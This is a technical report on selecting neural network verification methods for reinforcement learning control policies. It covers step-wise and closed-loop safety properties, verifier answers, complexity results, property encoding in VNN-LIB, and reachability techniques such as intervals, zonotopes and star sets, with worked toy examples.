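# Choosing a neural network verification method for a reinforcement learning policy

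## What is verified: the policy, the property and the possible answers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network can and cannot output over a whole set of inputs. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that reasons mathematically about programs instead of testing them. A verifier takes a network and a claim about it, such as that a robot's controller never selects "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, and tries to prove the claim or find an input that violates it. This report covers control and decision policies trained with reinforcement learning, not large language models.

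### From rewards to a policy network

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives the current state of its environment and selects an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. For a small problem, a table can hold the value of every action in every state, but a robot's distances and speeds vary continuously, so no table is large enough and a neural network replaces it. In deep Q-learning, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023), the network takes the state as input and outputs one score per action, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking it. Other training methods produce a network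 that outputs a probability for each action. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) treats the agent in that case as taking the most probable action. With either kind of network, once training ends and the weights stay fixed, the policy network f is a function that always gives the same output for the same input.

Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, with ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, in which case it outputs zero. Once it is fixed which units are active, the network is linear, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear overall. This structure makes exact proof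 possible but also computationally demanding.

The usual way to check a policy is to run it for many episodes and count the failures. If it crashes in one episode out of 10,000, then 1,000 test episodes have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of showing no crash. More episodes help, but the input space is effectively infinite, and Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that a network that performs well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs. A policy's actions, unlike an image classifier's outputs, also determine which states come next, so a slightly different floor or a slower motor can lead the policy into states that no test episode visited.

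### One decision, or the whole loop

The simplest property concerns one decision of the policy, without the environment's response. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines this step-wise problem as a triple (f, X, Y), where f is the policy network. The input set X contains the inputs over which the claim must hold, typically all states within a small distance of some nominal state, to allow for sensor noise. The unsafe output set Y contains the outputs that count as a violation. The property holds if no x in X has f(x) in Y.

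For example, a robot might score three actions: y0 for forward, y1 for left and y2 for right. X contains every sensor reading close to "obstacle directly ahead", and Y contains every output with y0 ≥ max(y1, y2), since the robot would then drive forward (counting a tie as unsafe). A single number, the margin, can express such a condition. It is positive exactly when the selected action is acceptable, and here it equals max(y1, y2) − y0.

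Readers should check whether a paper uses Y for the unsafe outputs or the desired ones. Liu and colleagues and Landers and Doryab use it for the *desired* outputs. The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines Y as the unsafe outputs but uses it for the desired ones in its worked example. Someone who copies a desired set into a tool that expects an unsafe one will get the answer to the opposite question. From here on, Y always means the unsafe outputs.

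A very small network will serve for calculation. Its inputs are x1, the closeness of an obstacle ahead, and x2, the sideways offset, each between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU units and one output, the margin of turning over driving forward:

m = c − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

X is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The policy is safe when m is positive, so Y is the set of outputs with m ≤ 0. The constant c varies from example to example. The policy is deliberately badly trained, because the margin never rises as the obstacle comes closer. At the point (1, 0), where the obstacle is straight ahead and as close as the scale allows, both units receive 1, both are active, and m = c − 2. At (−0.5, 1), the units receive 0.5 and −1.5, only one is active, and m = c − 0.5. With c = 1.5, the two margins are −0.5 and 1, and the negative one refutes the property. With c = 2.5, they are 0.5 and 2, which are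 both positive but don't prove that the margin is positive on the rest of the square.

The closed-loop problem adds the environment to the same network. It needs a model of the dynamics, which gives the next state from the current state and action; a set of initial states; a set of unsafe states, such as collisions; and a horizon, the number of steps or length of time over which the claim must hold. The policy is safe in this sense if no trajectory from the initial set enters an unsafe state within the horizon.

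Solving one problem does not solve the other. A robot may turn away correctly from obstacles at each step and still end up in a corner where no action avoids contact. Conversely, a step-wise violation may occur in a state that the robot can never reach from its starting positions. The closed-loop claim is usually the one people care about, but verifying it takes much more computation. The policy network runs once per step, so a claim about 100 steps of a network with 300 ReLU units involves 30,000 unit evaluations linked by the dynamics. Any error in the model of the dynamics also carries over into the guarantee.

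### Safe, violated, unknown

A verifier gives one of three answers. "Safe" means that no input in X produces an output in Y. "Violated" means that at least one does, and the evidence is a counterexample, a concrete input in X whose output lies in Y. "Unknown" means that the method ran out of precision, time or memory before it could decide. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) notes that a "violated" answer needs only one counterexample, while a "safe" answer requires establishing an inequality for every point in the input set. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once.

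A verifier is sound if it never reports "safe" when a violation exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite answer rather than "unknown". With a deadline, even a complete verifier may return "unknown". An unsound verifier is worse than a slow one, and the annual competition between tools scores them accordingly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 10 points for a correct definite answer, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and a deduction of 150 for a wrong answer.

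Tools often report their results as "sat" or "unsat". In the competition, "sat" means that a counterexample exists, so the property is violated, and "unsat" means that the property holds. Mazouni and colleagues use the labels the other way round, with SAT for a policy that always meets its specification, so it helps to check each tool's convention.

Most verifiers do not compute the exact set of possible outputs, which may be very complicated. They compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones, or an under-approximation, which contains only possible outputs and perhaps misses some. A handful of sampled outputs is already an under-approximation. What follows from each depends on whether it overlaps Y:

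| Computed set of outputs | No overlap with Y | Some overlap with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | safe | unknown |
| Under-approximation | unknown | violated |

If an over-approximation overlaps Y, the overlap may contain only outputs that the network never produces, so it does not show a violation (unless the whole over-approximation lies inside Y, in which case every input fails). Concluding "safe" from an under-approximation is a more dangerous mistake. SobolBox, one of the competition entries, does this by sampling and optimising outputs, then reporting "unsat" if none of the bounds it finds reaches Y. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound.

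The standard way to resolve an "unknown" answer is branch and bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over all of X. If the bound is positive, the answer is "safe". If it isn't, and a quick search finds no counterexample, the verifier splits the problem, either by cutting X in two along one input or by treating the active and inactive cases of one ReLU unit separately. It then computes a new bound for each part, which is usually tighter because fewer units can still be in either state. The verifier discards parts with a positive bound and keeps splitting the others until it finds a counterexample or has no parts left. If it splits on units, it must eventually finish, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed, and linear programming can then find the exact minimum of the margin.

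The competition results give some idea of how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry, searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, and it proved 544 instances safe. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on the same bounding library, adds branch and bound, and proved 1,982. Not all of the gap is due to splitting, since the winner also tightens its bounds in ways SuperSimple does not. The two were much closer on violated instances, at 1,007 against 1,182, so at least in this collection, most failures were easy to find, unlike most proofs.

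### Why exact answers can take so long

A network with N ReLU units has up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive units. The toy network has four. ACAS Xu, a much-studied set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, has 300 units per network, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Many never occur for any input, and good bounds can settle whole groups at once. Still, there are strong reasons to think no method avoids this growth in every case.

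Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Guy Katz and colleagues published the claim in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, called 3SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Adding up these outputs gives the number of satisfied clauses, and extra units rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Let Y be the outputs in which every clause counts as satisfied.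 A counterexample is then a solution of the puzzle, and "safe" means that the puzzle has no solution.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded in advance. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) relate the difficulty to the network's shape. With n units per hidden layer, h hidden layers and d inputs, the number of linear pieces grows at most like n^(hd). Under a standard conjecture of complexity theory, listing all the pieces is essentially the best any algorithm can do in the worst case. For a policy with two hidden layers and four inputs, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 256. With eight inputs, the factor is 65,536. So it is worth having a low-dimensional state description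 before choosing a tool.

Soltanalian shows in a single-author technical report that, again under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even after small random noise is added to every weight and bias. This is evidence against the idea that hard instances depend on rare alignments of the weights, which the randomness of real training would destroy. But an adversary still picks a worst-case starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

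Verifiers can often handle typical networks. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, about 94%, within time limits that mostly ran from seconds to minutes. The ACAS Xu checks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished; each now has a limit of 116 seconds. The 94% somewhat overstates how well the tool does in general, because a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the competing teams vote for it.

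Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 checks on six image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, of which 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. Two of the classifiers share the same wide architecture and set of images, but their developers trained and checked them for different sizes of input disturbance. For one, 14.33% of checks timed out, compared with 1.32% for the other. Running time therefore can't be predicted from the architecture alone, and a pilot run on a few dozen representative input sets is a better guide than theory.

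### Every input, or most inputs with stated confidence

When an exact proof would take too much computation, some methods give a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. A formal guarantee covers every input in X, while a probabilistic one means that, with a stated confidence, at most a stated share of inputs fails. Statistical model checking, for example, simulates the policy in a model of its environment and returns an estimate with an error margin, which Mazouni and colleagues describe as statistical evidence. Several competition tools offer a probabilistic mode for networks too large for their exact methods.

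The calculation is the same as for the test episodes, but solved for the number of samples. If the failing share of X is ε or more, the chance that n independent samples from X all pass is at most (1 − ε)^n. Showing with 99% confidence that the failing share is below 0.1% requires 0.999^n to be at most 0.01, which takes 4,603 samples. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, which is the main attraction of the approach.

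This guarantee permits failures in up to 0.1% of X, measured by the distribution from which the samples came. In operation, the policy's past actions lead it to the states it meets, so those states do not come from that distribution. Even if the two distributions matched, a controller that makes ten decisions per second could meet a failing state every 100 seconds on average and still satisfy the guarantee. Whether that is tolerable depends on what one bad decision can do. If a single wrong action means a collision, the guarantee has to cover every input, or another part of the system has to catch the failures.

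## Deciding which question the safety goal asks

Marzari and colleagues sort verification methods for policies in three ways. The first is the paradigm, which is formal if the guarantee covers every input and probabilistic if it covers only most of them. The second is the temporal scope, which separates step-wise methods from multi-step ones, which deal with the closed loop. The third is the strength of the guarantee, which is sound, sound and complete, or probabilistic.

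These categories help to narrow a search, but the labels on individual tools need checking. The survey lists two reachability tools, nnenum and PyRAT, as sound but not complete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' own descriptions, in which both teams claim completeness for ReLU networks. The survey also lists NNV, another reachability tool, as step-wise, although its developers use it for closed loops too. The right label often depends on the mode in which the tool runs. α,β-CROWN, for instance, is complete only with exhaustive branching or an exact solver. The survey's table is of little help for claims over time, because only three entries are multi-step and two of those give only probabilistic guarantees.

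### Five goals and the methods suggested for them

The survey's advice on choosing a method pairs five goals with groups of methods. One group, SAT-based solvers, turns the network and the violation into a single set of logical constraints and searches for a solution. Another, neuro-symbolic methods, combines the network with a certificate, which is a function of the state whose properties imply safety for all future time, or with a shield, which replaces unsafe actions at runtime.

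| Goal and suggested methods | Question | Answer returned | Assumptions | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local action safety: over-approximate reachability | Does every input near this state lead to an acceptable action? | "Safe" with bounds on the outputs, or "unknown" | X contains every input the sensors could deliver | Whether the next state is safe; after "unknown", whether a failure exists |
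| Falsification and debugging: SAT-based solvers | Does any input in X lead to an unsafe action? | A counterexample, or a proof that none exists | The network is small enough for the search to finish | How common failures are; whether the policy ever meets that input |
| Large state spaces or many states: linear relaxation, probabilistic bounds | Does the local claim hold at thousands of states, or for a large network? | A verdict per state, with some "unknown", or a bound on the failing share | Approximate bounds are tight enough; samples resemble the inputs in use | What happens between the checked states; which inputs fail |
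| Region-level risk: enumeration | Which inputs in X lead to unsafe actions? | A set of regions and their volume | The policy has few inputs | How often the policy enters those regions |
| Safety over a long horizon: multi-step or neuro-symbolic methods | Can any trajectory from the initial states become unsafe? | A proof up to the horizon or for all time, or "unknown" | A model of the dynamics with a known error | Anything the model omits |

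The groups of methods overlap. Linear relaxation, for example, is one way of doing reachability. It replaces each ReLU with linear lower and upper bounds to bound the outputs over all of X, which over-approximates the reachable outputs. The survey cites work on linear relaxation under reachability. A user may therefore run the same program to check one state or ten thousand.

Most current tools also mix techniques. According to the developers' descriptions in Kaulen and colleagues' report, α,β-CROWN is built on linear relaxation but uses mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, for smaller networks. NeuralSAT combines the clause learning of SAT solvers with over-approximation. CORA handles both single decisions and closed loops. NNV has a probabilistic mode, and its exact mode can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs, as enumeration does. So it makes more sense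 to choose a row by the answer it provides than by the technique.

Falsification is also not limited to SAT-based solvers. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) places it among the validation methods that give weaker guarantees than verification, because a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. A complete solver can prove this, but a developer who only wants some failures to study may not need one.

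### How much evidence stands behind the advice

The survey reports runtimes of step-wise tools on ACAS Xu and on policies for three other tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and Dubins rejoin (steering an aircraft back into formation). All the policies are fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions, and the tests cover sensor noise but not the environment's response. The last three tasks appear to come from a benchmark that Veena Krish of Stony Brook University proposed for the 2022 competition. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes these networks as small, with 129 to 512 neurons. Krish took them from research on closed-loop robustness, which requires running the one-decision check repeatedly.

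This evidence supports some pairings better than others. Bound-propagation methods begin to outperform exact solvers as the number of instances grows, which supports the advice for checking many states. The evidence is much weaker for high-dimensional states, since CartPole has four state variables and LunarLander has eight. The runtimes are totals, so they do not show which tool finds counterexamples fastest. For enumeration, the survey reports separate tests on the same three tasks and a small aircraft problem, and two of the methods compared are the survey authors' own.

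The survey has no benchmark for multi-step verification, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and temporal specifications in a standard way. Their fifth pairing therefore rests on argument. The argument is convincing, since a step-wise proof does not settle the closed-loop claim, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the multi-step methods. Closed-loop benchmarks exist outside the survey. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points to ARCH-COMP, an annual competition with a category for neural network controllers.

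### Questions to settle before choosing a tool

Must the claim hold for one decision, or over time? This comes first, because a precise answer to the wrong question is worth very little. Suppose that a car's policy chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating, and that a verifier proves it brakes whenever an obstacle is within 5 m. The car drives at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², so its stopping distance is

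v² / (2a) = 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 m.

If it starts braking at 5 m, it hits the obstacle at √(100 − 2 × 4 × 5), or about 7.7 m/s. The local claim is true, but the car still crashes because it needed to brake earlier, at distances the claim does not cover. The ACAS Xu networks are a real-world parallel. Most research on them checked open-loop properties, but Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* and found an early version unsafe.

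The proof about 5 m is enough for a car that never exceeds √(2 × 4 × 5), or about 6.3 m/s, provided that something else enforces the limit. A better solution is to put the stopping distance into the property. If the policy decides every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another metre before it reacts, so the property becomes that the policy brakes whenever an obstacle is within 13.5 m. A car that starts farther away than this, never exceeds 10 m/s and brakes as modelled will then always stop before a stationary obstacle. This combines a step-wise proof with an argument about the dynamics, an idea that certificates generalise. For traffic, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026) gives a formally proven definition of safe distance that could serve as the starting point.

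The closed-loop claim also depends on the model of the dynamics, and especially on its error. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 16.7 m, and a car that begins to brake at 12.5 m is still moving at 5 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. A proof that assumes exactly 4 m/s² doesn't apply on that road. A model that allows anything from 3 to 5 m/s² covers both roads, but it makes the proof harder because the set of possible trajectories is larger. Most methods assume known or well-approximated dynamics, and Marzari and colleagues list mismatch between model and reality as an open problem. Without a usable model, nobody can prove the closed-loop claim. The remaining options are testing on the real system and step-wise proofs, whose connection to safety is then a matter of engineering judgement.

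Whether to ask for a verdict, an example or a map depends on how the result will be used. Someone deciding whether to release a policy needs a verdict, a developer retraining it needs examples, and an engineer adding a fallback controller needs to know where that controller should take over. For the small network from the previous section with c = 1.5, the verdict is "violated" and the point (1, 0) is an example. The map is the set of points where the two ReLU terms add up to at least 1.5, which covers about 14% of the square, on the side where the obstacle is close. An exact map also provides the other two answers, since an empty map proves safety and any point in the map is a counterexample. But it usually takes far more computation, so it is a poor choice when a verdict is enough.

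The choice of method depends on the number of inputs, units and queries. Cutting each of five inputs into ten intervals gives 100,000 boxes, which take about 28 hours to check at one second each. Eight inputs give 100 million boxes, which take more than three years. Good methods split only where they have to, but this growth is why input splitting works best for policies with few inputs. PyRAT's developers split on inputs for smaller networks and problems, and on ReLU units for larger ReLU networks. The number of queries matters just as much. Checking 10,000 states takes 69 days at ten minutes per state, but 17 minutes at a tenth of a second. With that many states, it makes sense to run a fast method first, even if it leaves a few hundred "unknown", and then use a slower, exact tool on those.

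The user can then ask whether a small stated error is tolerable. This question comes later because a probabilistic method can reduce the computation needed but cannot turn a local claim into a claim over time. The direction of the error matters as well as its size, so an error of 0.3% means little until the user knows which kind of mistake it counts. If a map labels some safe states as unsafe, the fallback controller takes over too often and the robot loses time, but if it labels unsafe states as safe, the robot may crash.

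### Writing the property down

Verifiers usually take one file containing the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a general format for trained networks, and another containing the property in VNN-LIB, a text format that the annual competition uses. A VNN-LIB query is a list of assertions about the network's inputs and outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true at once, so the assertions must describe a *violation* of the property. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the format has no direct way to express a claim about all inputs, so the user has to negate the claim by hand.

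Suppose that the car's network receives the distance divided by 100 m and the speed divided by 10 m/s. Its outputs are the scores for braking, coasting and accelerating, in that order, and the highest score wins. The violation of the 5 m claim is then:

```
(assert (>= x[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= x[0,0] 0.05))    ; distance from 0 to 5 m
(assert (>= x[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= x[0,1] 1.0))     ; speed from 0 to 10 m/s
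(assert (or (>= y[0,1] y[0,0])     ; coasting at least equals braking
            (>= y[0,2] y[0,0])))   ; or accelerating does
```

The names x and y stand for the inputs and outputs, and the last assertion defines the unsafe set Y. If the solver returns "unsat", the policy always brakes within 5 m, but the car in the example still crashes.

The choice between "or" and "and" is easy to get wrong. The violation of "always brakes" uses "or", because either of the other actions breaks the claim. The violation of "never accelerates" uses "and", because the car accelerates only if that action scores at least as high as both braking and coasting. With "or" instead, the solver would also report a policy that correctly coasts but ranks accelerating above braking. Landers and Doryab encode "never turn right" by requiring the score for left to exceed the score for right. This is exact if there are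 only two actions. If the vehicle can also stop, it is stricter than necessary, since the policy may prefer right to left and still stop. Forbidding several actions requires an "and" condition for each, joined with "or".

With ≥, a tie counts as a violation, which is the cautious choice. Whether it is accurate depends on how the software that picks the action handles ties. NumPy's argmax function returns the first of several equal scores, so in this car ties would go to braking and > would be correct, as long as the order of the outputs stays the same. Some networks choose the action with the *lowest* score, so every inequality must be reversed. ACAS Xu is one of them, according to the MathWorks documentation. One of its standard properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The property is violated if the score for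 "clear of conflict" is lower than or equal to the score of each of the other four advisories.

### Scaling the inputs and choosing X

Most policies receive scaled inputs, while people think in metres and seconds. If the query above contained 5 instead of 0.05, X would include distances of up to 500 m. The verifier would still return a definite answer, but about a claim nobody meant to check. ACAS Xu shows how easily this can happen. CAISAR's *acas xu*, a page in the documentation of a verification platform, gives the property about an approaching intruder in physical units, with distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet. MathWorks notes that the networks in its example accept such values directly, whereas the competition's versions need rescaled data. Yes/no inputs cause a related problem. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common practice of encoding them as 0 and 1 and letting X contain everything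 in between. This keeps the query simple, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds to no real situation.

X should contain every input that the network could receive in the situations the claim covers, including inputs affected by sensor error. The corrected claim covers obstacles within 13.5 m. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m, it may report 13.7 m, and if the speedometer can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, it may show 10.5 m/s. The upper bounds on distance and speed in the query therefore become 0.137 and 1.05.

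Papers often use one radius ε for all inputs instead, as in the survey's navigation example. Here, the speed error is 0.05 after scaling and the distance error is 0.002. A common ε of 0.05 would allow distance errors of 5 m, and the policy might fail on readings that the sensor never produces. An ε of 0.002 would leave out nearly all of the speed error and could yield a "safe" verdict that doesn't hold on the road. VNN-LIB accepts separate bounds for each input, so speed can use 0.05 and distance 0.002.

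The corrected query is still stricter than safety requires, because the policy must brake 13 m from an obstacle even at walking pace. Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the exact boundary is curved, but verifiers are mostly designed for linear conditions. A practical solution is to divide the speed range into bands and write one query for each, using the stopping distance at the band's highest speed. For speeds up to 5 m/s, that distance is 3.1 m before allowances for reaction time and sensor error.

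### Definitions that cannot be copied as printed

The survey's Example 1, the one that uses Y for the desired outputs, gives the condition max(y1, y2) > y0 for a robot that must not drive forward. A query with this condition returns "sat" for a robot that always turns away and "unsat" for one that always drives into the obstacle, so the dangerous robot passes. The correct violation condition requires both y0 ≥ y1 and y0 ≥ y2.

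The survey's definition of reachability-based verification also needs care, because under it a violation exists exactly when the whole set of reachable outputs lies inside Y. For the small network with c = 1.5, the margin ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and Y contains every margin up to 0. The range is not entirely inside Y, so the definition gives no violation, even though (1, 0) is a counterexample. The verifier should check whether the range overlaps Y instead.

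### Checking the query before trusting the result

The two files do not record what the numbers mean. Roy and colleagues describe how VNN-LIB matches the declared inputs and outputs to those of the ONNX file by order, and a type checker compares only their types and shapes. Nothing indicates that output 0 is braking. A few trial runs catch most mistakes of this kind:

- Run the query without the assertion about the outputs. The result must be "sat". Otherwise the input bounds contradict each other, X is empty, and any network would pass.
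- Feed a familiar state, such as an obstacle 2 m ahead, into the ONNX file with the scaling from the query, and compare the chosen action with that of the deployed policy.
- Lower the bias of the braking output by a large constant, so that the network never brakes. The query must now return "sat".

Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format had no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version with a precise grammar and ready-made parsers. Version 2.0 also allows several copies of one network in a query. Two copies can represent two consecutive decisions, with assertions that describe how distance and speed change in between, so a query can express a claim about a few steps if the tool supports multiple copies.

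A VNN-LIB file can be used with more than one group of methods. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a worked example for NNV, loads such a file into a reachability analysis and returns "violated", "holds" or "unknown". Once the query is right, running it through a second tool takes little extra work.

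## Proving a safe action around a given state: reachability methods

Reachability methods compute a set that contains every output the policy network can produce from X, then compare that set with Y. The comparison is easy. The main difficulty is choosing what shape of set to pass from layer to layer. A simple shape takes little computation but adds outputs the network never produces, and too many of these make a proof impossible.

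### Pushing a set through the network

A network alternates between weighted sums and ReLUs. A reachability method starts with X, computes a set containing every value the first weighted sums can take, then does the same for the first ReLUs, and continues to the output. Each step may add impossible values but never drops a possible one, so the last set, called the enclosure here, is an over-approximation of the outputs.

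The simplest shape is a box, which stores one lower and one upper bound for each unit. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, the method takes the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative one. The ReLU never decreases, so the method can apply it directly to both bounds. This method, called interval bound propagation, takes about as much computation as running the network twice. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, places it among the faster methods, but with looser bounds.

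The toy network with c = 3.2 shows where the looseness comes from. Its margin is

m = 3.2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

On the square, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −2 to 2. After the ReLUs, each unit lies between 0 and 2, so the lower bound on the margin is 3.2 − 2 − 2 = −0.8. This is negative, so interval bounds fail to prove the property, even though the true minimum is 1.2. The first unit outputs 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so they never reach 2 together. When both are active, x2 cancels and they add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2. The interval method bounds each unit separately even though both depend on x2, so its bound of −0.8 corresponds to an impossible state in which the obstacle is both fully to the left and fully to the right.

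Zonotopes keep track of such shared dependence. A zonotope is the set of all points

p + α1·g1 + … + αl·gl, with every αi between −1 and 1,

where p is the centre and the vectors g1 to gl are called generators. A box is a special case. A weighted sum transforms a zonotope exactly, since the method only has to apply the weights to the centre and to each generator, and units that depend on the same input continue to share the same α.

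Precision is lost at the ReLUs. If a unit is active for the whole set, or inactive for the whole set, the step is still exact. Otherwise the ReLU bends the set, and a zonotope can't bend. The usual remedy encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the method writes it as z/2 + 1/2 + ε/2, where ε is a new factor between −1 and 1. In the toy network, the two units then add up to

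x1 + 1 + (ε1 + ε2)/2

Here x2 cancels, so the sum is at most 3 and the margin is at least 0.2. A single pass therefore proves the property, which intervals could not do.

However, a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it also contains values that a ReLU never outputs, such as negative ones. Its upper bound on the margin is 4.2, whereas intervals give the true maximum of 3.2. Zonotopes also take more computation, because every unit that can be either active or inactive adds a generator, and each later layer has to transform all the generators. For an ACAS Xu network, the zonotope starts with five generators, one per input, and could end up with 305.

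Star sets use the same formula as zonotopes but let α range over any set described by linear inequalities. Liu and colleagues note that star sets include all zonotopes and need not be symmetric. This allows the method to treat the ReLU exactly. Where a unit can be either active or inactive, the method splits the star at z = 0, sets the unit to zero in the negative part and leaves the positive part unchanged (*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, 2023). The final union of stars is exactly the set of possible outputs. The toy network produces four stars, with lowest margins of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 3.2, so the method finds the true minimum of 1.2.

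The number of stars can double at every such unit. To avoid this, *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) keeps a single star and encloses both pieces of the ReLU in a triangle, which adds one variable per unit. In the toy network, the triangle has the same upper edge as the zonotope's band, z/2 + 1, but excludes everything below ReLU(z). The lower bound on the margin therefore stays at 0.2, and the upper bound falls to the correct value of 3.2.

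| Set | Toy margin over the whole square | Where precision is lost | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box (intervals) | −0.8 to 3.2 | Dependence between units | Agate, n2v |
| Zonotope | 0.2 to 4.2 | Symmetric band around each undecided ReLU | CORA, PyRAT, n2v |
| Single star | 0.2 to 3.2 | Triangle around each undecided ReLU | NNV, nnenum, n2v |
| Union of stars | 1.2 to 3.2 (exact) | Nowhere, but the number of stars can explode | NNV, nnenum, n2v |

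The main drawback of stars is that their bounds take more computation than those of zonotopes. For a zonotope, the largest value of a unit is its centre value plus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries. For a star, finding this value requires solving a linear program, and the method may need to solve two for every unit. The tool paper *NNV* (2020) describes a version of the star algorithms that solves as few of these programs as possible. Stars can also require many numbers to describe. In the vehicle system of *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025), a star requires on the order of 100,000 numbers, compared with on the order of ten for the zonotope that replaces it.

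The exact version can still be practical on small networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) cites an evaluation on ACAS Xu in which exact star analysis was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, the solver researchers first used to verify these networks. The single-star version was about 118 times faster. The comparison is old, and Reluplex is no longer a demanding baseline, but the results suggest that exact analysis was roughly six times slower than single-star analysis on these 300-unit networks.

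### What current tools do

The table gives each tool's main set types, but most tools combine several. According to the developers' descriptions in Ladner and colleagues' competition report, NNV first samples inputs in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose enclosure called the relaxed star, then the tighter approximate star with zonotopes as a filter, and finally the exact star where possible. A parameter controls how loose the relaxed star may be. The relaxed star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact one (*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, 2026). All three are sound, but only the exact star is complete.

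nnenum likewise works with several levels of abstraction around a core of star sets, and Kaulen and colleagues' report mentions zonotopes and linear bounds among them. PyRAT uses several variants of zonotopes. CORA pushes many zonotopes through the network at once on a graphics processor. n2v, a Python successor to NNV, offers all the shapes in the table, which makes it convenient for comparing them on one policy. Agate, an early-stage tool, relies on plain intervals and makes up for their looseness by splitting X.

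For a policy with a handful of inputs and a few hundred units, zonotopes are a reasonable first choice, with stars as the fallback if too many answers come back "unknown". Intervals are worth trying first only if they are fast enough to allow a lot of splitting.

### Reading the enclosure

As with any over-approximation, an enclosure that does not intersect Y proves the policy safe on X. If the enclosure lies entirely inside Y, every input in X violates the property. Otherwise, the result is "unknown". With a margin, the result is "safe" if the lower end of its range is positive, a violation for every input if the upper end is zero or less, and "unknown" otherwise. When every input violates the property, any point of X is a counterexample.

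Definition 2 in the survey by Marzari and colleagues reports a violation only if the whole enclosure lies inside Y, so it can miss a policy that fails on just part of X. More sensor noise can also make a policy pass. In the toy network with c = 1.5, if X contains the inputs with x1 between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, intervals put the margin between −0.7 and −0.1. That range is entirely unsafe, so Definition 2 correctly reports a violation. If X is enlarged to the whole square, the margin range becomes −2.5 to 1.5, which is no longer entirely unsafe, and Definition 2 reports no violation even though X still contains the original failing inputs. Adding inputs to X can only make a safety claim harder to satisfy, so a valid test can't switch from reporting a violation to reporting none when X grows.

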